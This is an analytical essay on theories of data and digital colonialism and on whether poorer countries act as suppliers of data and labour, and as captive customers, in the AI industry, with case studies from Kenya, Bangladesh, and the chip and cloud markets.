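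They conclude that this is a new stage of colonialism. They argue that the data grab is preparing the way for the next stage of capitalism, as the first colonial landgrab did for industrial capitalism. This is the boldest part of the argument and the hardest to test, since they describe that next stage as still undefined. Someone could accept every earlier step, and agree that companies take far too much, without thinking the change is on the scale of the conquest of the Americas.

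Data colonialism can happen wherever there are people to record, though Couldry and Mejias expect it to do the most damage where it overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. In one of their examples, a woman's fitness app sells her information to third parties, which might affect her health insurance premiums. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the idea to developments within the American government.

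### Ownership of software, hardware and networks

Kwet set out his theory of digital colonialism in the journal Race & Class in 2019. The Institute of Race Relations quoted his thesis: "Instead of the conquest of land, Big tech corporations are colonising digital technology". His 2021 essay *Digital colonialism* defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially.

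Kwet's first premise is that whoever owns the computing infrastructure decides what everyone else can do with it. Free software, for example, has a licence that lets users study, change and share the code, so if a ministry runs it on its own machines, no supplier controls how the ministry uses it. But if the ministry moves to a cloud service, the program runs on the provider's computers. The ministry may still have the right to change the code, but it can't change the copy it uses. Kwet therefore thinks that control of software is worth little without control of hardware and networks.

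He then argues that American companies own most of this infrastructure outside China. He cites figures from the economist Sean Starrs, who put the American share of profits in software and IT services at 76 percent and China's at 10 percent. In technology hardware, the shares were 63 percent and 6 percent. Ownership also helps the American state. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others had shared information with the National Security Agency.

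Kwet argues that this position strengthens itself. A company with more data can build a better AI service, which attracts more users, who supply still more data. He compares this to how colonial powers imported raw materials and sold back manufactured goods, and concludes that the South is in "a situation of permanent dependency".

Kwet's main case is South African education. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. It also proposed that the national department collect data on pupils, starting in school and continuing into adulthood for those who kept their accounts. Kwet thinks the companies want their products in schools because children get used to the software they learn on, and some of those children will later write software themselves.

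This is a plausible way for a supplier to become hard to replace, but the case doesn't show that South Africa would have done better with another. The profit figures don't show harm either, because a company can earn most of an industry's profits while selling its customers something better than they could get elsewhere. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the position strengthens itself, and "permanent" is a strong word for an industry whose leading companies have changed several times.

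Couldry and Mejias have a different worry about Kwet's account. They think everything he reports could be described as global surveillance capitalism, meaning business built on monitoring people, that happens to operate in former colonies. If so, calling it colonialism adds no explanation. Kwet could reply that he doesn't need a new kind of colonialism, because he thinks the old economic imperialism has continued through new technology.

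### Who defines the problem

Two papers from 2020 add points about AI that are not central to either theory. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane asks who decides which African problems need solving, and how. Facebook had used satellite images and computer vision to map where people live across much of Africa, and presented the project as humanitarian work. Birhane objects that the company had appointed itself an authority on the continent's population.

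She also argues that Western AI is often poorly suited to African problems, and that importing it holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on foreign infrastructure. The second claim resembles the dependency theorists' worry about cheap imports. It needs the same kind of evidence, because an imported tool may put a local competitor out of business or give a local company something to build on.

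In *Decolonial AI*, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac look for places where colonial hierarchies survive in how people build and use algorithms. One is the testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Nigeria's 2015 election before the campaigns that made it notorious in Britain and the United States. A second is AI governance, where a few rich countries write most of the principles.

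Mohamed worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and much of the paper is advice to researchers on how to recognise these patterns and learn from the communities they affect. Couldry and Mejias note that the paper's target is narrower than theirs. A company could follow much of the advice and keep collecting as much data as before. But the advice is easier to act on, and it doesn't depend on whether the data industry is literally a form of colonialism.

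### How far the analogy holds

Couldry and Mejias admit that the data industry looks very different from the Spanish Empire, but they say they are comparing colonialism's function, not its form. In their 2019 article, that function is to give capitalism a new source of growth by taking resources and making the taking seem normal. On this view, a difference counts against the analogy only if it affects the function.

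The most obvious difference between data colonialism and historical colonialism is violence. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that the data industry's methods are not colonialist, because they lack colonialism's physical brutality, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias respond that colonisers also ruled by other means, such as law and supposedly scientific record-keeping, and that companies today can rely on two centuries of capitalist habits instead of force. That explains how a company could take so much without an army, but the moral difference remains, since much of what made colonialism evil was that colonisers killed and enslaved people. People who hear Google called colonial will think it is being accused of something comparable, however the speaker defines the word.

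The analogy has more support on consent. Spanish conquerors sometimes read indigenous people the Requerimiento, a document that told them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face war and enslavement. The listeners usually understood none of it. Couldry and Mejias compare this to the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading them. The historian Quinn Slobodian finds the comparison strained. He argues in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, while most users don't notice their data being collected, and that users get real pleasure and convenience in return.

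Couldry and Mejias call consent "beside the point", partly because data about other people can be enough to classify someone. Suppose a lender finds, from the records of thousands of people who agreed to share them, that borrowers who charge their phones irregularly tend to default. It can then turn down a new applicant after learning only how she charges her phone. Requiring her consent would have protected her very little. Couldry and Mejias also think constant monitoring damages the space a person needs to be a self at all, and that no agreement can make up for this. But it surely matters whether people would still agree if they understood the bargain, because if most would, it is harder to call the arrangement dispossession.

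The analogy is weakest on depletion. A farmer can't plant a field that a settler has taken, but a hospital still has its X-rays after a company copies them, and can train its own model on them or share them with someone else. Google made a similar point in 2019, when it said that data is more like sunlight than oil. Couldry and Mejias noted that Google said this one day after it was fined $57 million over its privacy practices, and thought the comparison conveniently avoided the question of who had a right to the data.

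Being able to copy data doesn't make it free for the taking. A person whose medical records leak still has the records, but she has lost her privacy. A hospital can also lose out if it signs a contract that stops it from sharing its X-rays with anyone else, or if a competitor's model trained on them makes the hospital's own model worthless. These losses come from exposure, exclusive contracts and unequal means of using the data, not from the data running out, so they are easier to repair than a landgrab. A government could require a company to share the data it has collected without forcing anyone to leave their home.

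Sovereignty is also a problem for the analogy, at least when it is applied to countries. Colonial powers replaced local governments or made them subordinate, and colonial courts could not force the colonial power to obey them. Slobodian points out that states have become much better at blocking digital services or making companies comply with their laws. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than a month, until the company obeyed its orders.

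Couldry and Mejias draw their reply from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended colonial conquest. According to Schmitt, European powers first occupied land without any ordinary legal right to it, and their occupation then gave rise to a new legal order that recognised their titles. Couldry and Mejias think data companies have done the same. The companies collected the data first, and lawmakers now regulate its use without challenging continuous collection. This argument is a little unfair to the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose. But companies can define their purposes broadly, and they have largely continued the collection they began before the law existed.

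In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review of *Data Grab*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025) argues that Couldry and Mejias are too optimistic in treating law mainly as a defence against the companies. Contracts and trade secrets give companies exclusive control over the data they collect, and companies lobby for helpful laws at home and in international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Trade rules can therefore limit what even a formally sovereign government may do.

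Defining colonialism by its function includes too much. English landlords who enclosed common land also took a resource, made the taking seem normal and helped capitalism grow, but nobody calls this colonialism. Couldry and Mejias need a further criterion to exclude such cases. They give one in their 2021 article, where they locate colonialism's core in a vision that entitles a few people to the world's resources because their way of understanding the world is supposedly valid for everyone. Some of the grander talk about AI fits that description, but a supermarket that records what its customers buy fits it much less well, even though the theory covers both.

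### Objections from other scholars

Decolonial scholars, who study how colonial ways of thinking outlasted the empires, have criticized the theory of data colonialism for its emphasis on extraction. They see a claim to superior knowledge as the core of colonialism. In their view, the original wrong was that Europe mistook its own view of the world for the objective one and dismissed what everyone else knew. A reader who learns mainly that companies extract data may conclude that better privacy laws would solve the problem, and never ask whether data is the right way to understand a community.

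Couldry and Mejias say much the same in places. They criticise "cognitive injustice", the assumption that collecting ever more data is the only path to knowledge, and insist that any struggle over technology is also a struggle over knowledge. So the complaint is about emphasis, but this makes a practical difference. *Data Grab* gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation that records and preserves its own language. A privacy law might have stopped a foreign company from collecting the recordings, but it wouldn't have produced a Māori archive on Māori terms.

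Arun's main criticism also concerns knowledge. She thinks that talk of extraction misleads by suggesting that data has a raw form, when someone has to choose the categories. People who build a dataset that sorts others by race or gender have already decided what the options are. She suggests that recording data is often less like stealing a community's oil than like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. Couldry and Mejias do discuss harmful classification, but according to Arun they blame the algorithms more than the datasets. Her comparison suits AI well. A speech model that handles Yoruba badly does harm because of what its makers left out, and anyone looking only for theft would miss that harm.

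Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, objects that the theory treats colonialism, the data industry and even the self as if each had a fixed essence, and so overlooks their particular histories, especially in China. Others also worry that one grand theory will obscure how much places differ. Couldry and Mejias reply that companies push the same practices almost everywhere, so opponents need an equally general theory. A general theory can still allow for different outcomes in different countries. This seems right as far as it goes, but the theory doesn't help much in predicting whether an app that records a market trader's repayments will help her get her first bank loan or sell her details to someone else.

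China is difficult for both theories. Couldry and Mejias treat China and the West as the two centres of data colonialism. They argue that profit drives Silicon Valley's model, while control drives the Chinese Communist Party's. But they define data colonialism as the conversion of life into data for profit, so a police database that makes no money fits the definition poorly. If they widen the definition to include it, the term will cover both a government that watches its own citizens and a company that collects data to sell products, and readers may overlook how different these are.

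Kwet mostly leaves China out. He argued in 2021 that Chinese technology companies mainly served their home market, apart from a few successes such as Huawei's 5G equipment, surveillance cameras and TikTok. Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2025), in *Resistance Technologies*, go further and describe China as a country of the Global South that opposes American imperialism by competing with it. That description is hard to reconcile with the experience of places where Chinese companies are the foreign supplier. *Of Bloatware and Spreadsheets*, a study of Nairobi, describes how cheap Chinese handsets opened up informal markets to digital businesses, from crypto-wallets to delivery platforms. Many such phones run Google's Android, so a Kenyan user may rely on both a Chinese manufacturer and an American software company. Kwet's division into software, hardware and networks describes this user's position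 well, as long as one doesn't assume that the same country owns every layer.

### Where the theories part from dependency theory

Dependency theorists ask what a country produces and who controls the technology, while Couldry and Mejias ask what data collection does to people's lives, so the two can reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose Brazil built its own frontier AI company, with Brazilian engineers and data centres, and trained its models on every message that Brazilians send. A dependency theorist would count this as a success, because Brazil would have gained the kind of industry that Cardoso thought dependent countries lacked. Couldry and Mejias would still call it data colonialism, even though the company was Brazilian. If Brazil instead banned nearly all collection of personal data, they would approve, but the country would still depend on imported software.

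The remedies differ accordingly. Prebisch wanted Latin America to industrialise, and the obvious digital equivalent is to build local data centres and companies. Couldry and Mejias warn that "technological sovereignty" can be as threatening as data colonialism when governments practise it as nationalism, citing Russia and Iran. They helped found a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, which calls for boycotts of extractive technology, taxes on the large companies, and the return of data to the people who generated it. They don't want individuals to sell their own data, because a market in data would make its collection look legitimate.

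Kwet's diagnosis is much closer to dependency theory. He writes about an unequal division of labour, and his argument about computing infrastructure resembles Cardoso's about machines that make other machines. But the abstract of his 2019 article, as Synapse Social reproduces it, calls for decentralised technology under the direct control of the people who use it. He doesn't want a national champion with its own closed software.

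Slobodian thinks that critics of digital empires have neglected the nation-state, which succeeded most empires. He recalls that Latin American governments campaigned in the 1970s and 1980s for a new international information order, to end the North's control of cables and news services. He sees Brazil's recent push for local data storage and data centres as a similar effort. Many critics distrust this approach, because authoritarian states have taken it furthest and because formal independence from those empires did not end colonial hierarchies.

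Dependency theory also accounts better for people who gain from the arrangement. Slobodian complains that writers on digital empire divide the world into colonisers and colonised, though real empires relied on local middlemen. Cardoso put such middlemen at the centre of his account. In South Africa they would include CloudEd, a local startup that worked with Google to win school contracts. Slobodian adds that more than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds. An American whose phone tracks her may therefore receive a little of the profit through her pension, while a Kenyan with the same phone usually won't. Couldry and Mejias are right that both are subjects of the data industry, but their theory makes this difference easy to overlook.

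### The East India Company and "digital colonialism 3.0"

The language of empire has become very common. Slobodian lists five recent books on technology with "empire" in the title, among them Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), and reports that Couldry and Mejias's 2018 article has over 2,000 academic citations. He thinks the word is better for rousing people than for analysis.

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares frontier AI laboratories to the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India. In its account, a country first relies on a laboratory's models, the laboratory then gains the power to set norms, and the country finally loses what the paper calls cognitive sovereignty. It proposes fairer access to compute, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that customers can leave.

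This comparison avoids one of Slobodian's objections, since the East India Company was a private business and not a state. But the Company used an army as well as trade to become a government, and it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 after winning battles. If conquest turned trade into rule, the history gives little reason to expect that reliance on an AI model will do so by itself. The case for guaranteed exit is sound without the comparison, because a customer who can leave is less exposed to a supplier's decisions.

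The term now also appears in Chinese state media. In a Global Times opinion article, the Fudan University scholar warned of "digital colonialism 3.0". He argues that the first version rested on gaps in internet infrastructure and the second on mobile internet, cloud computing and large platforms, and that AI has brought the third. His best evidence is an American executive order that seeks worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and governance models. It encourages companies to export complete packages, from hardware to applications, and by July 2026 the US Commerce Department had received 78 applications. This is a very clear example of what Kwet describes, a state and its companies trying to supply every layer at once.

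The article nevertheless changes the term's meaning. It attributes digital colonialism to "a small number of Western countries", so China can appear only as an alternative. It describes the victims as countries that lose their development rights and digital sovereignty, and does not mention people whose own governments monitor them. Couldry and Mejias named China as one of the two centres of the problem, but the article omits that part of their theory. Its proposed remedy includes Chinese open-source models and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

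None of this refutes the charge. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both championed national self-determination and had obvious reasons to want the European empires gone, but they were still right that the empires should go. When a producer state's newspaper makes the charge, though, readers have reason to check whether the definition would also apply to that state. Kwet's definition would, because it covers any country that uses digital technology to dominate another. His focus on the United States is therefore a factual claim that could become outdated.

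The Fudan scholar says the credibility of his alternative depends on voluntary participation and measurable public benefits. Some Chinese technology meets such a standard better than others. A ministry that downloads an open-weight Chinese model can keep running it without permission from anyone in China. If the same ministry rents a Chinese cloud service, the provider can cut it off, just as an American provider could. Couldry and Mejias would object to both models if their developers had treated everyone's words and pictures as free training material.

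## Are poorer countries suppliers of data and labour?

Critics who call poorer countries suppliers to the AI industry may mean any of four things. Developers copy text, pictures and video from the public internet to train their models. They also keep some of what people type into chatbots and other AI products. They pay people, often through contractors, to label data and screen disturbing material. And governments hand over official records, sometimes as a condition of aid or trade. A country can supply a lot of one and hardly any of another. Kenya, for instance, is well known for its data workers, but the text that developers train on contains very little Swahili.

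### Text and pictures from the open web

Few frontier developers publish a full list of what they train on, so researchers study large public collections. The non-profit Common Crawl archives web pages and describes its data as a primary training source for many language models. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that English makes up 42 percent of these pages, although only about 18.5 percent of the world's people speak it. Arabic makes up 0.7 percent of the pages, and 4.1 percent of people speak it. The imbalance is greater in the datasets that developers share on the website Hugging Face, where English accounts for 57 percent of the volume and Arabic for 0.2 percent.

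*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that all African languages together account for less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, compared with 13.3 percent for Russian. FineWeb2 is a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English.

This is partly because people have put less online in these languages, but the way developers collect text may matter too. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 3.8 percent of all web pages are in Hindi, but only 0.75 percent of those on the million most visited sites. A collection that favours popular sites would therefore miss most of the Hindi online.

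A document's language also doesn't reliably show where it comes from, since a Lagos newspaper published in English counts as English. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which sorts web documents by region, found that the main local languages other than English account for at most 5 percent of the documents from Middle Africa, the Caribbean and Oceania, so language shares greatly understate what those regions contribute.

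Pictures give a more direct measure of where data comes from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used captions to locate pictures of twenty common things, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. The United States, Britain and Canada supplied 48 percent of the pictures, Africa 3.8 percent and South America 1.8 percent. A country's share was closely correlated with the size of its economy. These captions were all in English, which puts South America at a disadvantage. Among pictures with captions in four other languages, most came from countries where people speak those languages.

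Dataset compilation is even more concentrated. According to *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), North American and European datasets hold 93 percent of the text and about 60 percent of the speech and video in the collections it covers. These figures classify datasets by who compiled them rather than whose words they contain, so Swahili radio recorded by a Californian company would count as American.

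So frontier models probably use relatively little text from the South given its population, though the absolute amounts can be large. Half a percent of four billion documents is 20 million. A model trained without any African-language text would probably still write English and computer code about as well. Some developers also need less human-written text. Wilson and colleagues note that other AI models generated about 40 percent of the training text for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

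### What users type

Conversations with a chatbot may be worth more to a developer than old web pages, because they show what people want and where the model falls short. Kant's warning in New Delhi that companies refine their models on Southern data seems to be mainly about these conversations, but the companies publish little about where they come from.

The public evidence comes from a free research site where people could try different chatbots. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a million collected there in 2023 and found that 76 percent were in English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, although about 14 percent of internet users speak one of them. The sample is weak evidence about commercial products in 2026, because the people who tried chatbots in 2023 were unusual and many Indians write to them in English anyway. The South's share has probably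 grown a good deal as more people there have started using AI, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

### Labelling and moderation

There is much better evidence that people in poorer countries do the industry's data work. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya online. Workers reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material. Some worked directly for large technology companies, which makes it harder for those companies to blame contractors for the conditions. One author belongs to Techworker Community Africa, a workers' organisation in Nairobi. That may have made it easier to reach workers, but those with grievances may also have been more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common these conditions are.

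In Bangladesh, many people see online work as a prestigious tech job. *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) draws on eight months of fieldwork there between May 2024 and August 2025 and interviews with 34 people. Fifteen of them had labelled data, and many of the 34 had also done other online work such as design. Some rented computers in internet cafés and learned from videos in languages they didn't know well. They complained of exploitative wages and unreliable payment, and some pretended to be in the United States to get work. Clients often made them sign confidentiality agreements or banned them from including finished work in their portfolios. Workers who can't show what they have done will find it hard to ask new clients for higher pay.

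The figure of $1.50 an hour in E-International Relations comes from an opinion article and is the bottom of the range. Time magazine gave a more detailed case in January 2023, when it reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay a contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for labelling work by Kenyans who took home between about $1.32 and $2. The workers labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover managers, benefits and other costs. Even so, OpenAI was willing to pay several times what the workers received, which suggests that paying them another dollar an hour would not have made the work too expensive.

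Demand for the simplest work may be falling. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would hire ten times as many specialist tutors, according to Business Insider. Developers also use one model to label or grade what another produces. These examples don't show how many people in Nairobi or Manila have lost work as a result.

Workers can also lose their jobs when a platform leaves their country. In March 2024, Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut down in Kenya with very little notice, Rest of World reported. Scale could send the tasks to another country, but the Kenyan workers had to find a new employer.

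### Health records for aid

The clearest recent case of a government exchanging data for aid is Kenya's health agreement with the United States. The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and then offered new agreements directly to governments. Kenya signed the first one on 4 December 2025. The United States promised up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to spend $850 million of its own. In return, according to ProPublica, Kenya will give American officials access to health data for seven years, two years longer than the funding lasts.

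*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025) describes several protections in the data agreement. Kenya will provide combined figures and withhold data about individuals "to the maximum extent practical". The United States may use the data only for the purposes of the agreement. Kenya keeps sole ownership, and Kenyan law prevails in any conflict. Kenya can also restrict or stop the sharing if the United States cuts its funding, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*. Jerving (2025) reported that Kenyan officials refused to sign a separate specimen-sharing agreement that the Americans badly wanted.

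Maleche and colleagues nevertheless describe this as ownership without control. The permitted purposes are very broad, and Kenya has no clear way to check what the Americans do with the data or make sure they delete it. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) adds that the agreement doesn't mention AI. Someone could use AI to identify patients from supposedly anonymous data, or train a model on the data and keep the model after access ends.

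A Kenyan senator, Okiya Omtatah, and a consumer group challenged the agreement in court. On 19 December the High Court found that Omtatah had an arguable case about privacy, public consultation and Parliament's role, and it blocked the agreement (Kenya Law, *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs*, 2025). The Court of Appeal lifted the block on 12 May 2026 (Capital FM, 2026). The judges, who published their full reasons in October, thought that patients who relied on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could die if it stopped (EFE, *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud*, 2026). They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional, and the case was still pending in late November (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026).

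Other governments have accepted more or refused altogether. Uganda agreed to give American officials direct access to nine health data systems, including the one that manages patients' records, though the agreement also calls for removing anything that identifies a person. Zimbabwe turned down a $367 million offer. According to allAfrica, its spokesman objected that the country would provide "the raw materials for scientific discovery" without any assurance of getting the resulting medicines. This is very close to Prebisch's complaint. Ghana also refused. The Americans had asked it for 25 years of health records in return for five years of funding, according to *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026). That article comes from China's state news agency, which has its own reasons to publicise the dispute. But refusals have been the exception, and by October at least 36 countries had signed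 agreements of this kind.

It isn't clear that any of this supplies AI companies. The State Department told ProPublica that it receives only the kind of combined, anonymous data that countries have shared for years to fight disease. A count of malaria cases by district helps to track an outbreak but is not much use for training a model to read X-rays. Patients' individual records would be far more valuable for training, and some of the experts ProPublica consulted thought the terms were too vague to prevent companies from using them commercially. The administration also plans to have private companies manage and process the data. There is a real risk that companies will exploit these records, but no evidence so far that a frontier developer has trained a model on them.

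### Exploited or left out

The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists was nothing compared to "the misery of not being exploited at all". She was thinking of places such as South-East Asia and the Caribbean, where many people could not find steady work. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, made a similar point about the health agreement when he told ProPublica that he thought his country would be exploited if it signed, but that people would die if it didn't.

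Robinson's remark is a good reason to be careful about remedies that end the relation, but it doesn't excuse exploitation. A Kenyan who labels data may be better off with the job than without it and still have a fair complaint about her wages, because she could do the same job on better terms. But if European governments banned models trained on cheaply labelled data, she might lose the job. If they made companies pay labellers more, she would probably keep it, unless a model or someone in another country could do the work for less.

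Most speakers of African languages have the opposite problem, since developers take very little from them. Azime and colleagues report that three well-known models did worse on African languages than on those of any other region. On seven tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 81 points in English and 67 across fourteen African languages. That model came out in 2025, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap. But Azime and colleagues put all but 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages in their lowest category, for languages that still lack the basic material for AI. They also note that most safety research concerns English, so people who use these languages may get weaker protection from harmful answers as well as worse service.

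If a chatbot misunderstands Wolof speakers, its developers need to use more Wolof. A ban on scraping would make that problem worse, though it would help writers who object that companies took their work without paying and who need those companies to use less of it or pay for it. Many people working on neglected languages are therefore trying to get more data into models. Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to help it broaden its collection. In Latin America, the Latam-GPT project aims to train a model on the region's own data, according to *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025).

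Defenders of the supplier claim can reply that companies may exploit some groups and neglect others, such as English-speaking data workers in Nairobi and Wolof speakers in Dakar respectively. One person can also experience both, if she labels English text for low pay and then finds that the model works very poorly in her own language. This reply is correct, but it means that critics need more than one remedy and can't treat evidence of neglect as evidence of extraction.

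Neglect can also lead to extraction, because people who badly want a model that understands them may give their recordings away on poor terms. But a developer who wants a good Wolof model needs an hour of recorded Wolof much more than another million pages of English, so Wolof speakers could bargain if they acted together. Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation, controls an archive that companies can't easily get elsewhere. The price a language community could charge would depend on how many paying customers the developer expected to gain.

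### Which flows amount to dependency

Text scraped from the web meets at most one of the four tests for dependency, that of asymmetry. If developers stopped using African-language text, speakers of those languages would get a worse service, while the developers would lose little. But scraping hardly affects what a country produces or whom it trains, and leaving out a neglected language would usually do more harm than scraping it. Individual writers may still be right that companies should have paid them.

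User data would count as self-reinforcing if Kwet is right that it attracts users who supply more data, but without figures from the companies this is a guess. The effect also matters only if people can't easily switch to another provider.

Data work clearly meets the test of asymmetry, as Scale's departure from Kenya showed. Some evidence suggests that it also conditions domestic choices. Rahman and Sultana report that the Bangladeshi government promotes platform work as a national development priority, so this work may affect which skills people learn. Low pay counts as harm if companies could afford to pay more, and the OpenAI contract suggests they sometimes could. But it isn't obvious that doing the work makes it harder to leave. Confidentiality agreements hold some workers back, but losing labelling jobs is a different problem for a country from being unable to give them up.

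The health agreements come closest to dependency. Losing the money would hurt Kenya far more than losing the data would hurt the United States, and the appeal judges let the agreement go ahead largely for that reason. The agreement also affects Kenya's domestic policy, since Kenya has promised to spend more on health and to maintain the systems the Americans use.

The right comparison for judging harm is a better agreement, not the old American aid, which was no longer on offer, or a world in which Kenya needed no aid. ProPublica reports that some countries negotiated shorter terms and more protections after the outcry in Kenya, so better terms were probably available. However, nobody has yet shown that Kenya's terms have harmed patients.

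Self-reinforcement is the test that the health agreements are least likely to pass. Kenya must keep sharing data after the five years of funding end, but it is also supposed to pay for more of its health system itself, which would make it less reliant on American money. The health agreements are still the strongest of the four cases, but they have the weakest connection to frontier AI.

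## Are poorer countries captive customers?

Nearly every country buys AI made abroad. Only the United States and China host frontier developers, so France, Japan and Chile all import their best models. Critics who call poorer countries captive customers make the stronger claim that these countries couldn't leave a supplier even if it treated them badly. A simple test is to ask how long a customer would need to switch suppliers, and how much switching would cost, if its current supplier doubled its price tomorrow.

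Whether poorer countries are captive customers depends on the part of the supply chain. Suppose Ghana's health ministry offers nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. A company in Accra may have built the application, which sends each question to an American model. The model runs in a cloud provider's data centre, probably outside Ghana, on chips designed by a Californian company and made by a Taiwanese one. The ministry could replace the application or the model much faster than anyone in Ghana could replace the chips.

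### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that run AI outside China. Taiwan's TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. The United States therefore relies on foreign companies for chips too, but those companies also need American designs and customers, so the relationship is closer to interdependence than it is for a ministry in Accra, which has nothing that Nvidia depends on.

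AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Buyers can avoid Nvidia more easily than they can avoid the United States. Google designs its own chips, and in the third quarter of 2026 its partner Broadcom shipped enough of them to equal about two million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a unit. That was double the previous quarter's total, but Google is also American. The main alternative to American chips comes from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The US government also warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export rules.

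A supplier has less hold over a country that owns chips than over one that rents them, because a chip keeps working after the sale. The supplier regains some of that hold when the country wants more chips or needs replacements after perhaps five years. Engineers may also have to rework programs written for Nvidia's software to make them run well on other chips.

The US government has more power here than any company. The November licence rule covers five countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also allows the Commerce Secretary to add others after consulting colleagues. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a worse status under American export law. Also in November, Qatar reached an agreement with Washington that allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the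 U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Few countries in the Global South have that much money to bargain with.

The common figures for who has AI chips rest on incomplete data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 paper by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, is the source of the often-repeated estimate that the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. Its data covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total. Another popular figure, that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, comes from a June 2025 New York Times article. The article drew mainly on research by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford,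 who checked where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips and found them in only 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America. Their count leaves out machines that governments and companies keep for their own use.

The claim that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have the compute they need is even less well supported. The UN Development Programme publicised it in 2024, using data from Zindi, an online community of African data scientists whose members may not be typical. But all of these sources would have to be very wrong for Africa to have much AI computing power of its own.

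A nurse in Kumasi wouldn't notice if an AI's answers came from a data centre in Europe, since they would take only a fraction of a second longer to arrive. Local data centres matter more to a government that wants legal control over its records or to a university that wants to train models.

### Cloud services

Amazon received about 29 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. Rich countries account for most of that spending, so these shares are an unreliable guide to the market in any one poor country. Alibaba and Huawei also sell cloud services in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

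Leaving a cloud provider is slow and expensive. An agency has to copy out its records, often for a fee, and rewrite any programs that rely on the provider's own databases. Then it has to retrain its staff and test everything before it can turn the old system off. Customers in rich countries have the same trouble. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched cloud provider each year. This is the kind of comparison Lall asked for, and it suggests that being stuck with a cloud provider is not peculiar to poor economies.

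Rich countries can do more to keep customers from being locked in to a cloud provider. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. Providers accept this because they want to keep selling in Europe. Ghana could pass the same law, but a provider might stop offering some services there rather than comply. Providers would be less likely to do that if a group of African countries adopted a common rule.

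### Models and applications

Models are much easier to replace. A programmer can often connect the nurses' chatbot to another company's model in an afternoon, although it might take weeks to check that the new model gives safe answers about doses. Several good models are also available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 the four leading companies, all American, were within 25 points of each other. A 25-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer only about 54 percent of the time.

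Falling prices also make it hard for companies to keep their customers. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that customers have little reason to stay with a provider if a competitor will soon offer something better for less.

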